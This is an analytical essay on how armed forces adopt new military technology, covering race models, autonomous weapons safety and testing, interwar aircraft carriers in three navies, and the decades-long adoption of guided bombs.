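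Countries can also race because they overestimate a rival's progress. American fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two countries gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, either can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. If the two are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits, and the danger is lower than when they are level. But if they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early, since a gamble is its best chance of winning. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In such a rivalry, the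 danger falls once the laggard catches up. Russia might take such a gamble to keep up with the United States, whereas Britain would be unlikely to.

Safety research can backfire in this model, because countries are more willing to use a safer technology. In one calculation with fairly low enmity, the overall chance of disaster dropped once each deployment of the most powerful version carried a risk above about 17%, because the country that was behind then preferred to wait. By the same logic, better target recognition might persuade an army to release autonomous weapons in towns where it would previously have kept a pilot in control.

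Stafford and colleagues find that their main results, including the laggard's gamble, also hold when accidents hurt mainly the country that deploys the technology. They point to the American armed forces' rapid move from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), suggests that in some cases the leader can prevent the gamble by sharing other discoveries if the laggard agrees to leave the risky technology alone.

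### Fear of a race without a race

These models show what follows from their assumptions, but it takes evidence to establish whether armed forces are racing, and Scharre doubts that they are. Scholars usually define an arms race by spending. One common definition is that military budgets grow by more than 10% a year after inflation, compared with a normal rate of 4 or 5%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1%. The published summary describes an "adoption competition" between the United States and China, which will be won by the country whose military organisations make the best use of AI.

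However, low spending is weak evidence that armed forces are not rushing to field autonomous weapons, although it is good evidence that they are not in a ruinously expensive race. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) gives a price of $300 for an AI guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. At that price, an army could fit 100,000 drones with modules for $30 million, a tiny share of a large defence budget.

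Scharre's main concern is haste. A force that believes it is in a race may shorten its tests even if there is no race, and its rival may see this and do the same. Armed forces are also used to accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

One of Scharre's examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Another example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment but still went into production before its first test flight. These examples suggest that slow bureaucracies can skip tests too.

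Neither example shows that foreign competition was to blame. The V-22's programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. This pressure comes from Congress and contractors, and armed forces would feel it even without a foreign rival. Fear of China could add to it, or give officials a respectable justification for a deadline they wanted anyway.

### Armed forces want weapons that work

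Horowitz thinks such arguments underrate soldiers' interest in having equipment that works. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that "militaries want their systems to work" and that a system with large safety flaws, by definition, does not work well. The article is about nuclear forces, where caution should be greatest, but Horowitz said much the same about battlefield weapons to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Commanders and operators may live or die by these weapons, so they have strong reasons to get them right, and Horowitz is therefore not very worried about an unreliable American drone swarm getting out of control.

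This is an objection to the race model's central formula, in which a country gains a point of performance for every point of safety it gives up. If unreliable weapons lose battles, testing improves performance up to some level, and the trade-off begins only when further precautions stop helping the user. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, likewise conclude that wartime pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much the precautions reduce performance, weighed against a force's preference for predictable systems.

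Some recent behaviour supports Horowitz. A defence official told Steckler that during the American navy's fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous technology became easier to get, because people still outperformed the machines. But Ukraine has also cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that troops did not care about the risk of failure, and that "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude is sensible for a cheap piloted drone, which usually fails by missing its target.

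Horowitz accepts that this restraint can fail. People tend to overrate a technology when it is new and stop looking for its errors. Governments that expect wars to be fought at machine speed may push AI on reluctant officers. A nuclear power that doubts its ability to retaliate after an attack is more likely to take risks with automation. Horowitz worries most about senior leaders trusting AI advice too much, since they may not receive the training and incentives that make operators careful.

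Horowitz and Scharre agree more than this contrast suggests. In their joint CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability* (2021), they write that armed forces naturally want weapons that work. But they add that forces arguably put safety second when they weigh accidents against falling behind a rival, and that the pressure to do so is greatest just before and during wars.

Whether an armed force treats a weapon's error as a reliability problem depends on who suffers from it. When American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the forces using them had a strong reason to want the fault fixed. If a drone mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army one, the unit that launched it may see the error only as the waste of a cheap drone. The unit may even count the strike as a success if the lorry burns.

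Unintended escalation is even harder to catch, because it can happen without a malfunction. A patrol drone that sinks a foreign boat during a crisis may have followed its programming exactly. A human captain would have understood that the order was to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A drone could pass all of today's tests and still sink the boat, because those tests mostly measure whether a weapon finds and hits its target.

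### What happened when forces hurried

THAAD, an American ballistic missile defence system, is the case that best supports Horowitz. Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had made such a defence seem urgent. The Pentagon awarded the contract in 1992 and began flight tests in 1995. THAAD missed on its first six attempts to hit a target. Steckler records that Lockheed, the manufacturer, blamed rushed development and poor quality control in its report to Congress. The Army did not field the system until 2008. Haste affected the design, but testing exposed the faults before any troops had to rely on the system. Such testing requires staff, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly three-quarters.

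American forces adopted the M16 rifle quickly during the Vietnam War, and it jammed in combat, sometimes with fatal results. In 1967 a congressional subcommittee put most of the blame on a new gunpowder and found that test data had not justified the change. Many soldiers also lacked cleaning kits. A jammed rifle directly endangers its user, yet the wish for a working rifle did not prevent these failures. The danger fell on soldiers in Vietnam, not on the people in the United States who had chosen the powder. Similarly, American submarine crews in the Second World War complained about their torpedoes for nearly two years before the Navy fixed all the faults.

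Both weapons did improve, in large part because troops complained. Users' interest in reliability therefore does lead to fixes, but late, and only as fast as reports of failures move up the chain of command. Those reports may be slower with autonomous weapons. A marine knows at once that a rifle has jammed, but a unit that sends a drone beyond radio range may never learn what it hit.

A weapon can also work as designed and leave the force that bought it weaker. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) argues that this happens when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service gambles on a new capability to close the gap, and funds it by cutting older ones before it knows whether the new one can do the job alone. *Dangerous Changes* (Kuo, 2022) applies the argument to British tanks between the world wars. The British army came to rely too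 heavily on tanks, with too little infantry and artillery support, and suffered for it in North Africa. Trials of a tank would not have revealed this problem, because it lay in the balance of the whole force. An army that gave up its artillery to pay for autonomous drones could make the same mistake even if every drone passed its tests. Kuo attributes the pressure to having too many tasks for the money, which a strong rival makes worse but does not create alone.

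Limits on submarine warfare protected people other than the submariners, and they collapsed in both world wars. Under the traditional rules, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so gave up its concealment and might be rammed or shelled. Germany restricted its submarines in 1915 and 1916, largely to keep the United States out of the war. Late in 1916, its naval staff calculated that unrestricted sinking would force Britain to make peace within about five months. The chancellor objected, then gave way, and the campaign began in February 1917. Britain held out, and the United States declared war in April. The United States later signed treaties that restated the old rules, but on 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

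Neither navy had to accept a less reliable weapon. The rule they dropped had made submarines less effective and more vulnerable, and it had mostly protected foreign sailors. CNAS notes that restraint on new weapons has often, though not always, failed in war even where both sides wanted it. In the Second World War, the European powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on their battlefields, partly because each expected the other to retaliate with gas.

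Some limits on autonomous weapons could likewise last longer than others in wartime. Software that stops a drone from attacking its own side's vehicles will probably stay in use, because the troops want it. A rule that the drone must turn away when it cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier is less likely to last, because it lets some military targets escape and protects only the people on the bus. Armed forces are more likely to keep that rule if the enemy can retaliate in kind, or if an important ally would object to dropping it.

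## Aircraft carriers between the world wars

The British, American and Japanese navies all had to decide what to do with aircraft carriers in the same years and made different choices, which makes the carrier one of the best cases for studying haste and caution. In 1918 only Britain had carriers in service, but by December 1941 the American and Japanese carrier forces were well ahead of the British one. None of the three navies raced to field carriers. Each built a few, used them at first to help battleships, and kept buying battleships until the fighting of 1941 and 1942 showed that carriers mattered more.

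The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored much of the research on this case. Its director, Andrew Marshall, thought the 1990s resembled the years after 1918. The office paid Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles to compare the British and American navies, and it supported the standard volume on interwar innovation, edited by Williamson Murray and Allan Millett. Marshall also suggested the Japanese case to Tsukamoto (2016), and Stephen Rosen helped to examine the resulting dissertation, *Japan's “Carrier Revolution” in the Interwar Period*. The work is careful, but these writers were looking for lessons about how to innovate, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

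### Eyes for the guns

Navies first wanted aircraft because, by the First World War, battleships could fire farther than their lookouts could see the shells land. An observer overhead could correct the aim and also find the enemy fleet. Other uses grew out of similarly specific problems. Airmen carried rifles and then machine guns to drive off enemy observers, and in 1915 they dropped torpedoes on ships that the British fleet could not reach through the Dardanelles. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) notes that hardly anyone started with a new machine and then looked for a use for it.

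A few officers foresaw a larger role for carrier aircraft. By 1917 Henry Mustin, who ran the American navy's flying school, described them as a force that could strike ships and land targets by itself. In the 1920s, though, the aircraft could not yet do this. Their bombs were too weak to sink a battleship, and a torpedo attack meant flying low and slowly towards a ship full of anti-aircraft guns. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the American navy secretary, warned against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". That caution was reasonable given what aircraft could do at the time, even though carrier aircraft went on to decide major battles in 1942.

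### Tonnage limits

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of carriers each, and Japan 81,000. It also let the United States and Japan each convert two large, half-built warships into carriers instead of scrapping them.

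The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga used 66,000 tons of the allowance, leaving 69,000. In 1927 a navy board proposed using the rest for five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. The navy built one, Ranger, and found it too small to carry torpedo planes. It then put most of the remaining tonnage into two larger ships, Yorktown and Enterprise. If it had ordered all five small carriers at once, it would have had little tonnage left to correct the mistake.

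Britain was already in that position, because it had built its carriers before anyone knew what made a good carrier. Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, a shorter comparison of the three navies, partly blames the treaty for Britain's outdated ships. Van Tol blames lack of money. The treaty's text supports van Tol, since it classed existing carriers as experimental and let their owners replace them at any time within the total tonnage limit.

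The treaty may even have helped carriers. Van Tol finds no good evidence that any American carrier would have come sooner without it, and suggests that in an unrestrained contest with Britain the Americans might have spent the money on battleships. But the treaty also left the Americans with too few carriers to practise using several together.

### Britain gives away its naval aviators

In April 1918 the British government merged the army's and navy's flying services into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The navy lost its pilots, including those who had been experimenting with attacks from carriers. From 1924 the navy shared control of a Fleet Air Arm, but the RAF still oversaw the design and production of its aircraft. Ministers decided only in 1937 to give the navy full control, which it received in 1939.

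The arrangement was bad for naval aircraft because the RAF's leaders justified their independence by promising to win wars with bombers. Money for carrier aircraft came at the expense of bombers, so the RAF consistently opposed plans for carriers to hold more aircraft. The arrangement also discouraged careers in naval aviation, because young men who wanted to fly joined the RAF, which promoted believers in bombing, and naval officers had better ways to reach senior rank.

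The effect on ideas was subtler. The officers who stayed in the navy liked aircraft and wanted them to find the enemy fleet and direct the guns. Van Tol thinks they were so clear about this purpose that they had little reason to consider others. They also lacked senior aviators to argue with them and a staff college with enough standing to test other ideas. A small carrier with few aircraft was adequate for spotting, and officers could learn nothing from such ships about what a large one could do.

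Later in the war, the Fleet Air Arm depended on American industry. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) reports that in one raid on oil plants in Sumatra in January 1945, only 12 of the 124 British carrier aircraft were British designs built in Britain.

RAF control was only part of the cause. The historian Geoffrey Till, whom Tsukamoto cites, gives more weight to Britain's strategic position. Britain had to prepare to fight Germany, Italy and Japan, and to protect London from bombers. Its carriers would often operate within range of land-based aircraft, so designers gave new carriers armoured decks and smaller hangars. HMS Illustrious was designed for 36 aircraft, while the slightly smaller USS Yorktown operated about twice as many.

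British carriers were still useful. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. British crews also worked out how to direct defending fighters by radar, a method the Americans copied in 1941. After the war the British developed the angled deck and the steam catapult, which allowed jets to fly from carriers. RAF control therefore explains the poor aircraft and the shortage of senior aviators better than it explains the ships themselves.

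This case also fits poorly with Posen's view that intervention by politicians spurs military change, because politicians had created the arrangement that held British naval aviation back.

### Games, exercises and promotion in the United States

The US Navy nearly lost its aircraft in the same way. Billy Mitchell, an army general, campaigned loudly for a single independent air force and had supporters in Congress. His campaign gave admirals a reason to back their own aviators and to show that aircraft were useful at sea.

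Their main instrument was the Bureau of Aeronautics, which the navy set up in 1921. Its first chief, William Moffett, had commanded a battleship, and he ran the bureau until his death in 1933. The bureau drew up the navy's aircraft budget, paid for research, trained aviators and had some say in their promotion. Moffett could therefore pay for unglamorous items such as better engine starters and the wires that stop a landing aircraft, without defending each one in the yearly contest for funds. Because he held the job for twelve years, he could also protect officers whose experiments might fail at first.

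Congress required that only aviators command carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations. An ambitious lieutenant could now become a pilot and still hope to command a ship. Since no pilot was yet senior enough for the biggest commands, the navy sent promising older officers on a short course to become airborne observers. The rule is the clearest example of the new route to high rank that Rosen considers essential.

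Meanwhile, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games on paper, using the bureau's figures for what aircraft could do. They learned that a carrier's power comes in pulses, because its aircraft attack together and must then return to refuel and rearm, whereas a battleship fires continuously. The number of aircraft in the air at once therefore matters most, and a carrier should strike first and target the enemy's carriers. Players knew so little about Japanese aviation that they usually gave the Japanese side American aircraft. Van Tol concludes that the need to cross the Pacific against Japan shaped the problem, but that technical rivalry with Britain did more to drive early American carrier development.

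Joseph Reeves headed the college's tactics department before he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. The navy then had one carrier, the Langley, a converted coal ship. According to a U.S. Navy history, fleet commanders tended to use it defensively, sending its aircraft to escort convoys and look for submarines.

Reeves wanted more aircraft in the air, but the flight deck limited how many the ship could operate. If each aircraft had to go below on the ship's single lift before the next could land, a large group would run out of fuel while waiting. His crews instead pushed each arrival forward to the bow and raised a wire barrier behind it, so that an aircraft that missed the stopping wires would hit the barrier rather than the parked planes. Once all the aircraft had landed, the crews moved them aft for the next launch. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, describes how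 Reeves also divided the deck crews into teams, each with one task and its own colour, a system that American carriers still use. The Langley had operated at most 14 aircraft. Within about two years Reeves had it operating as many as 42, although another U.S. Navy page gives its capacity as 36.

These experiments were dangerous. Moffett accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in peacetime to find out what was possible. This risk differed from that of fielding an untested weapon because the navy took it in exercises, with its own crews, to learn.

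The best-known exercise took place off Panama in January 1929. Saratoga left the slow battleships behind, approached at high speed overnight, and launched about 70 aircraft against the Panama Canal before dawn. The umpires ruled that the attack had wrecked the canal's locks, but also ruled, more than once, that the defenders had sunk Saratoga. Both rulings were reasonable, because a carrier could do heavy damage but was easy to sink.

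After this, learning slowed. Van Tol found no record of games at Newport in the 1930s on how to use several carriers together, which he calls puzzling because Reeves by then commanded the whole fleet. Nobody knew how to defend a carrier either. In 1936 Reeves insisted that the fleet must have aircraft able to fight other aircraft, but Hone and colleagues record that the Bureau of Aeronautics at first resisted. One of its officers suggested cutting a fighter squadron from each carrier until the argument was over. Existing fighters were hardly faster than the bombers they had to catch, and without radar they seldom had enough warning.

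### Japan puts its carriers together

The Japanese navy kept its aircraft because nobody outside the navy could take them away. The navy minister was always a naval officer, and parliament had little influence on naval policy. The navy created an aviation department in 1927 and grouped its carriers with destroyers from 1928, so the carriers trained regularly with the fleet. But it did not promote aviators as the US Navy did. About 90% of American naval pilots were officers, compared with around 10% of Japanese ones. According to Tsukamoto, only three of the twelve captains commanding Japan's operational carriers when the war began had been pilots.

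Even so, Japan was the first to mass its carriers. Most Japanese officers wanted to spread them out so that the enemy could not find them all at once. Minoru Genda, a fighter pilot, had proposed scrapping the battleships as a student in 1936, and a classmate wondered whether he had gone mad. Genda spent 1939 and most of 1940 as an assistant attaché in Britain, where he saw what the German air force achieved by attacking in large groups. When he returned, he argued for concentrating the carriers, and in April 1941 the navy formed the First Air Fleet.

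Genda was too junior to impose his ideas, but Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, could. Yamamoto was not an aviator by training, and as vice-minister he had gone along with building Yamato and Musashi, the largest battleships ever completed. He expected Japan to lose a long war against the United States, so he wanted to begin by attacking its fleet in Hawaii. The Naval General Staff thought this too risky and needed the carriers to cover the conquest of South-East Asia. It agreed to release four, but in October 1941 Yamamoto demanded all six large carriers and threatened to resign, and the chief of staff gave way.

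The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December sank four of the eight American battleships there and damaged the others, but the American carriers were at sea. Genda had wanted carriers to be the main target, but Yamamoto had chosen battleships, as Aizawa points out in *Admiral Yamamoto as an Innovator*. Yamamoto still measured an enemy's strength by its battleships, even though he used carriers more boldly than any other admiral.

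Japan's experience fits Rosen's theory only in part. A respected senior officer did sponsor the change, but few aviators held command, and the Japanese still massed their carriers before the Americans did. Tsukamoto argues in a dissertation that the shortage of senior aviators did limit what Japan could do with its carriers once the war had begun. Chuichi Nagumo, who led the strike force, had no flying background and relied on his staff. This is plausible, but Japan also had far less industry than its enemy, and at Midway in June 1942 it lost four of the six carriers. Losses on that scale make it hard to say how much difference more aviators in command would have made.

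Yamamoto's threat also shows that caution can end abruptly. The Japanese navy had treated carriers as auxiliaries for twenty years, then committed all its large ones to a single operation after a few weeks of argument. Japan was the weaker side and under an oil embargo, and the decision roughly matches what the models of technology races predict for a rival that has fallen behind.

### Buying both kinds of ship

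The British, American and Japanese navies all hedged by building both battleships and carriers. In 1937, Britain began five battleships and four armoured carriers. Between October 1937 and January 1941, the US Navy began ten battleships and one carrier. In the summer of 1940, after France fell and money stopped being scarce, it ordered eleven large carriers and seven more battleships. It completed all the carriers but none of those battleships. Japan converted its third giant battleship into a carrier after Midway.

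The Americans also hedged on aircraft, by delaying large purchases. In 1937 the General Board advised against building up a large stock of carrier aircraft because new models were quickly making old ones obsolete. The torpedo bomber the navy chose from 1934 designs could carry 1,000 pounds for 700 miles. Its replacement, designed in 1939, could carry 1,600 pounds for 1,200 miles. Since a hull lasts for decades, it made sense to build a few good ships early and buy their aircraft later.

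Combat settled the matter in stages. Skeptics could explain away Taranto because the Italian ships were at anchor. Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese bombers flying from land sank two British capital ships that were under way and firing back. In 1942 carriers decided the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, in which the opposing fleets never came within sight of each other. The Americans still took until 1944 to develop the carrier force into what van Tol calls the mature concept, an independent striking arm against targets at sea and on land.

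### What the case suggests about autonomy

Gunnery officers asked for spotter aircraft long before anyone asked for a replacement for guns. If autonomy follows the same path, armed forces will first buy autonomous systems that help the people and machines they already have, as adoption-capacity theory also predicts.

Technologies used as aids also tend to have tight limits. A spotter reported what he saw, and an officer on the battleship decided where to shoot. When aircraft became the main weapon, that decision moved to airmen a hundred miles from their admiral, and some of them chose wrongly. In May 1941, crews from HMS Ark Royal who were hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield by mistake. The cruiser survived, partly because many of the torpedoes exploded too early. Navies loosened their control over targets without planning to, because aircraft were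 most useful far away. Autonomous functions that enter service as aids could change in the same way, so tight limits early on are poor evidence that the limits will last.

How quickly navies adopted carriers depended heavily on careers and experiments, and outsiders can observe some of both. A force that takes autonomy seriously should promote its specialists, run exercises in which the new weapons may beat the old ones, and then change what it buys. The American navy did this at little cost in the 1920s, with three carriers and many war games on paper. Those games relied on reasonable figures for speed, range and bomb load, but nobody can yet write an equally simple rule for how often target-recognition software will mistake a decoy for a tank.

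### Where the analogy fails

Carriers created more jobs for officers. The US Navy grew from 1,260 pilots in 1937 to 49,819 in 1945, and it added staffs, schools and commands to support them. Moffett could win allies by offering young officers careers in aviation. Autonomous weapons appeal partly because they need fewer people, so their advocates may have fewer careers to offer, and adoption may be slower than it was for carriers. But officers resist losing their own jobs more than they resist others losing theirs. An artillery branch might welcome machines that replace pilots, and a force short of soldiers may not have to displace anyone.

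The other large difference is how long changes take. Yorktown took more than three years to build, and each navy had only a handful of carriers for most of the period. The British were stuck with poor designs for two decades. An army can replace bad software in days, though it can also copy a fault to every drone it owns just as fast. Slow building also helped the navies. For some twenty years they could not have rushed, as armies can with software, and they used part of that time to find out what carriers were for.

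A carrier is also a single, visible object. Diplomats could limit carriers by tonnage in 1922 because any naval attaché could see them being built. A navy either had carriers or did not, and few countries beyond these three could afford to try. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which are used in many different things. On that view, an armed force will make hundreds of small decisions about autonomy in different offices, rather than one overall decision, and may be cautious in some and hasty in others.

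Horowitz nevertheless uses the carrier to warn that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, which invented the ship but saw it as a source of spotters, while the Americans and Japanese turned it into a mobile airfield. This overstates the contrast, because American and Japanese officers also began with spotters, and most of them still believed in battleships in 1941. They differed from the British mainly in controlling their own aircraft and having enough deck space to discover that their view of the carrier was wrong.

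## Guided bombs and cruise missiles

Aircraft carriers went from experiment to main weapon in about 25 years, but guided bombs took almost 60. In September 1943 German airmen sank the Italian battleship Roma with bombs steered by radio. The war in Afghanistan in 2001 was the first in which most of the weapons American aircraft dropped were guided. Poor technology explains the first half of the delay fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the US Air Force spent nearly two decades after 1972 planning to fight mainly with bombs that usually missed, when it already had one that hit its target about half the time.

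In *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, Watts (2007) traces the whole history and blames much of the later delay on pilot culture. Watts flew fighters in Vietnam and later led part of the official Gulf War Air Power Survey. Andrew Marshall, whose office had sponsored much of the carrier research, helped shape Watts's study. Watts thinks the Air Force should have changed sooner, so his explanations of the delay deserve more caution than his figures.

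### Too few and too unreliable

Fifteen bombers attacked the Italian fleet, each carrying one Fritz X, a glide bomb weighing 3,454 pounds (Watts 2006, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*). A crewman watched the bomb fall and corrected its path by radio. Two bombs hit the battleship Roma, and another damaged a second battleship.

American airmen had some success with AZON, a bomb whose operator could steer it left or right but could not adjust its range. *From World War II to Drone Wars* (2025) calls the combat results of the television-guided GB-4 unsatisfactory, but credits the Navy's Bat, which steered towards ships using its own radar, with sinking several Japanese vessels in 1945.

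These weapons were too few to affect the course of the war, and for the next 25 years most guided weapons were unreliable or easy to counter. American crews in South-East Asia fired more than 600 Sparrow air-to-air missiles, whose hand-soldered electronics used vacuum tubes, and fewer than 10% brought down an aircraft. Colonel Robin Olds, who commanded a fighter wing in Thailand, replaced another disappointing missile, the Falcon, with the simpler Sidewinder. Horowitz would expect this of commanders whose crews' lives depend on their weapons.

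The Air Force and Navy nevertheless kept funding the Sparrow until solid-state electronics began to make it reliable in 1976. According to Watts, they persisted because fighters had no other good way to hit an aircraft in cloud, at night or beyond visual range. The Navy's submariners adopted homing torpedoes soon after 1945 for a similar reason, since an unguided torpedo would rarely hit a submerged submarine that could turn, dive or climb. Tank crews still relied on unguided shells in 2007 because a shell covers three kilometres in about two seconds, too fast for an enemy tank to get out of the way.

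On this account, armed forces adopt guided weapons early if the target is hard to hit and unguided weapons are inadequate. A bridge cannot move, so airmen could always hope to hit it by sending more bombers.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

In the early 1960s, engineers at the US Army's Missile Command built a pulsed laser to shine on a target and a detector that could find the reflected spot. The Air Force then paid two companies to design a bomb that would steer itself towards the spot. Texas Instruments won with a kit that fitted onto an existing bomb. The kit was so much cheaper than its rival's that the company could afford eight test drops instead of four, and it improved the accuracy during the tests.

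In the first combat trial, in 1968, crews dropped 76 of these bombs, and more than half hit their targets directly. From February 1972 to February 1973 they dropped more than 10,500, and about 48% were direct hits. By comparison, about half of the unguided bombs that F-105 pilots aimed at heavily defended targets in North Vietnam landed more than 500 feet away.

The bridge at Thanh Hoa, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, shows the difference best. Most supplies going south from Hanoi had to cross it. It was only 56 feet wide and rested on a massive concrete pier in the middle of the river.

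| | April 1965 to March 1968 | 13 May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | About 870 | 14 |
| Aircraft lost | 11 | Watts mentions none |
| Main weapons | Unguided bombs, with some guided weapons | 24 laser-guided and 48 unguided bombs |
| Result | No span fell, and traffic soon resumed | One span knocked off its support; no trains for the rest of the year |

Guidance does not explain all of this difference. The laser-guided bombs of 1972 weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, whereas the Bullpup, one of the guided weapons used in the early attacks, had a warhead of only 250 pounds. The figure of 14 aircraft also covers only those that dropped bombs, not their escorts. That summer the Air Force had just six of the pods that let a crew aim the laser while manoeuvring over heavy defences, so it surrounded the aircraft carrying them with escorts. The North Vietnamese soon got lorries across the bridge again,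 and American aircraft had to return. Even so, 870 sorties is about sixty times as many as 14, and escorts could not plausibly make up the difference.

Two weeks earlier, clouds had forced the Air Force to attack the same bridge without its laser-guided bombs. Airmen who doubted the new weapon cited the weather for years afterwards.

### Why the Air Force hesitated

General John Vogt had organised the 1972 air campaign around laser-guided bombs. By 1975 he commanded the US Air Force in Europe, where he expected cloud or darkness for much of the year. "Lasers simply aren't the answer in that kind of environment," he told an interviewer. His objection deserves weight because he had seen the bombs succeed and had no obvious reason to belittle them. But it was partly out of date by the early 1980s, when infrared equipment let some crews find and mark targets at night.

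Watts argues that a solution to the weather problem existed before the Air Force wanted one. In the late 1980s two companies successfully tested tail kits that guided a bomb by measuring the bomb's movements, without needing to see the target. Neither the Air Force nor the Navy put the kits into production. The kits' limited accuracy weakens this as evidence of prejudice. Their designers aimed to land a bomb within 30 metres (about 100 feet) of its target, but a 2,000-pound bomb usually has to fall within 15 to 20 feet of its target to destroy it.

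The Air Force also believed it had a cheaper answer. The F-16 fighter had a computer that showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land, and it was very accurate in peacetime competitions. Suppose the system errs by 5 feet for every 1,000 feet between the aircraft and the target. A pilot who releases at 3,500 feet in a 45-degree dive is about 4,950 feet from the target and misses by about 25 feet. If anti-aircraft guns force the pilot to release at 18,000 feet, the distance grows to about 25,500 feet and the miss to about 127 feet. Air Force leaders could have calculated this in 1980, but the Air Force trained at low altitude and did not confront the problem until Iraqi guns forced its pilots to bomb from high altitude in 1991.

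Pilots had reason to like unguided bombs because squadrons ranked pilots by their skill in dive-bombing, which laser guidance made much less valuable. Air Force leaders also preferred spending money on new aircraft to spending it on bombs. Watts, who served in such units, suspects that status mattered a good deal, but he offers little direct evidence beyond the long delay in adopting guided bombs.

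Guidance could be expensive too. The US Army tried to put laser guidance into an artillery shell called Copperhead, whose electronics had to survive being fired from a gun. The Army planned to buy 133,058 shells but bought 24,845 after the price per shell rose about 550%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A soldier also had to keep a laser on the enemy tank for the last 13 seconds of the shell's flight.

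Fear of a powerful rival did little to shorten the delay. The United States spent those years preparing to fight a much larger Soviet tank force in Europe. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, warned in 1984 that accurate conventional weapons could approach the effects of nuclear ones. Soviet officers took the threat from American guided weapons more seriously than much of the US Air Force did.

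### Satellites, cheap kits and fewer civilian deaths

The planners of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, several of them middle-ranking officers, made guided bombs central to it. The campaign convinced the Air Force of the weapons' value, although they performed less well than their supporters first claimed. The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that pilots of the F-117, a stealth aircraft, hit their chosen points with nearly 80% of 2,065 bombs. Congress's auditors later argued that the true figure might be as low as 55%, largely because they did not accept pilots' reports without good video. Either rate was far higher than unguided bombs could achieve. But on the second day, F-117s missed with 22 of their 42 bombs because of the weather.

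That failure revived interest in the tail kits, and in 1991 the Air Force and Navy merged their separate projects. The merged project produced the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that adds a satellite-navigation receiver to the older movement sensors. The crew gives the bomb coordinates before release, and movable fins steer it there through cloud, smoke or darkness. The programme's manager fixed a maximum price at the start. By 2005 the kits had cost about $21,000 each on average, and a complete bomb cost about $33,000.

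The bomb's low price excludes the cost of the satellites. RAND put the cost of the navigation system at more than $8.3 billion from 1974 to 1995, and each replacement satellite cost tens of millions of dollars to build and about as much to launch. The American armed forces needed the satellites for many other purposes, so using them to guide the bomb added almost no cost. Few other countries could spread the cost this way, which is one reason Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, could still describe long-range precision attack as virtually an American monopoly.

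The next table shows how quickly practice changed once the kits arrived. The weapon numbers come from Watts, with those for 1999 and 2003 calculated from his totals, and the shares are rounded from official American counts. Those counts did not all cover the same things, and Watts considers the 1999 data the least accurate, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

| Campaign | Guided weapons used by American forces | Guided share of all bombs and missiles |
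|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 17,160 | About 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 6,000 | About 30% |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 12,001 | Nearly 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 18,400 | Nearly 70% |

By late October 2001 American aircraft were dropping about 80 JDAM guided bombs a day in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon paid for a second production line because it feared running out. After decades of slow adoption, the military was now fielding guided weapons quickly, but their autonomy was still limited because people chose the target coordinates.

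Politicians also favoured guided weapons because they wanted to avoid civilian deaths. In June 1972 American crews used guided bombs to destroy the generators of a hydroelectric plant north-west of Hanoi without breaching the dam beneath them. The plant would have been off limits to bombers carrying unguided bombs. Between the two wars with Iraq, American and allied aircraft sometimes dropped laser-guided blocks of concrete on air defences that the Iraqis had placed beside mosques and schools. Accuracy spared some civilians, but it also led politicians to approve attacks they would otherwise have refused.

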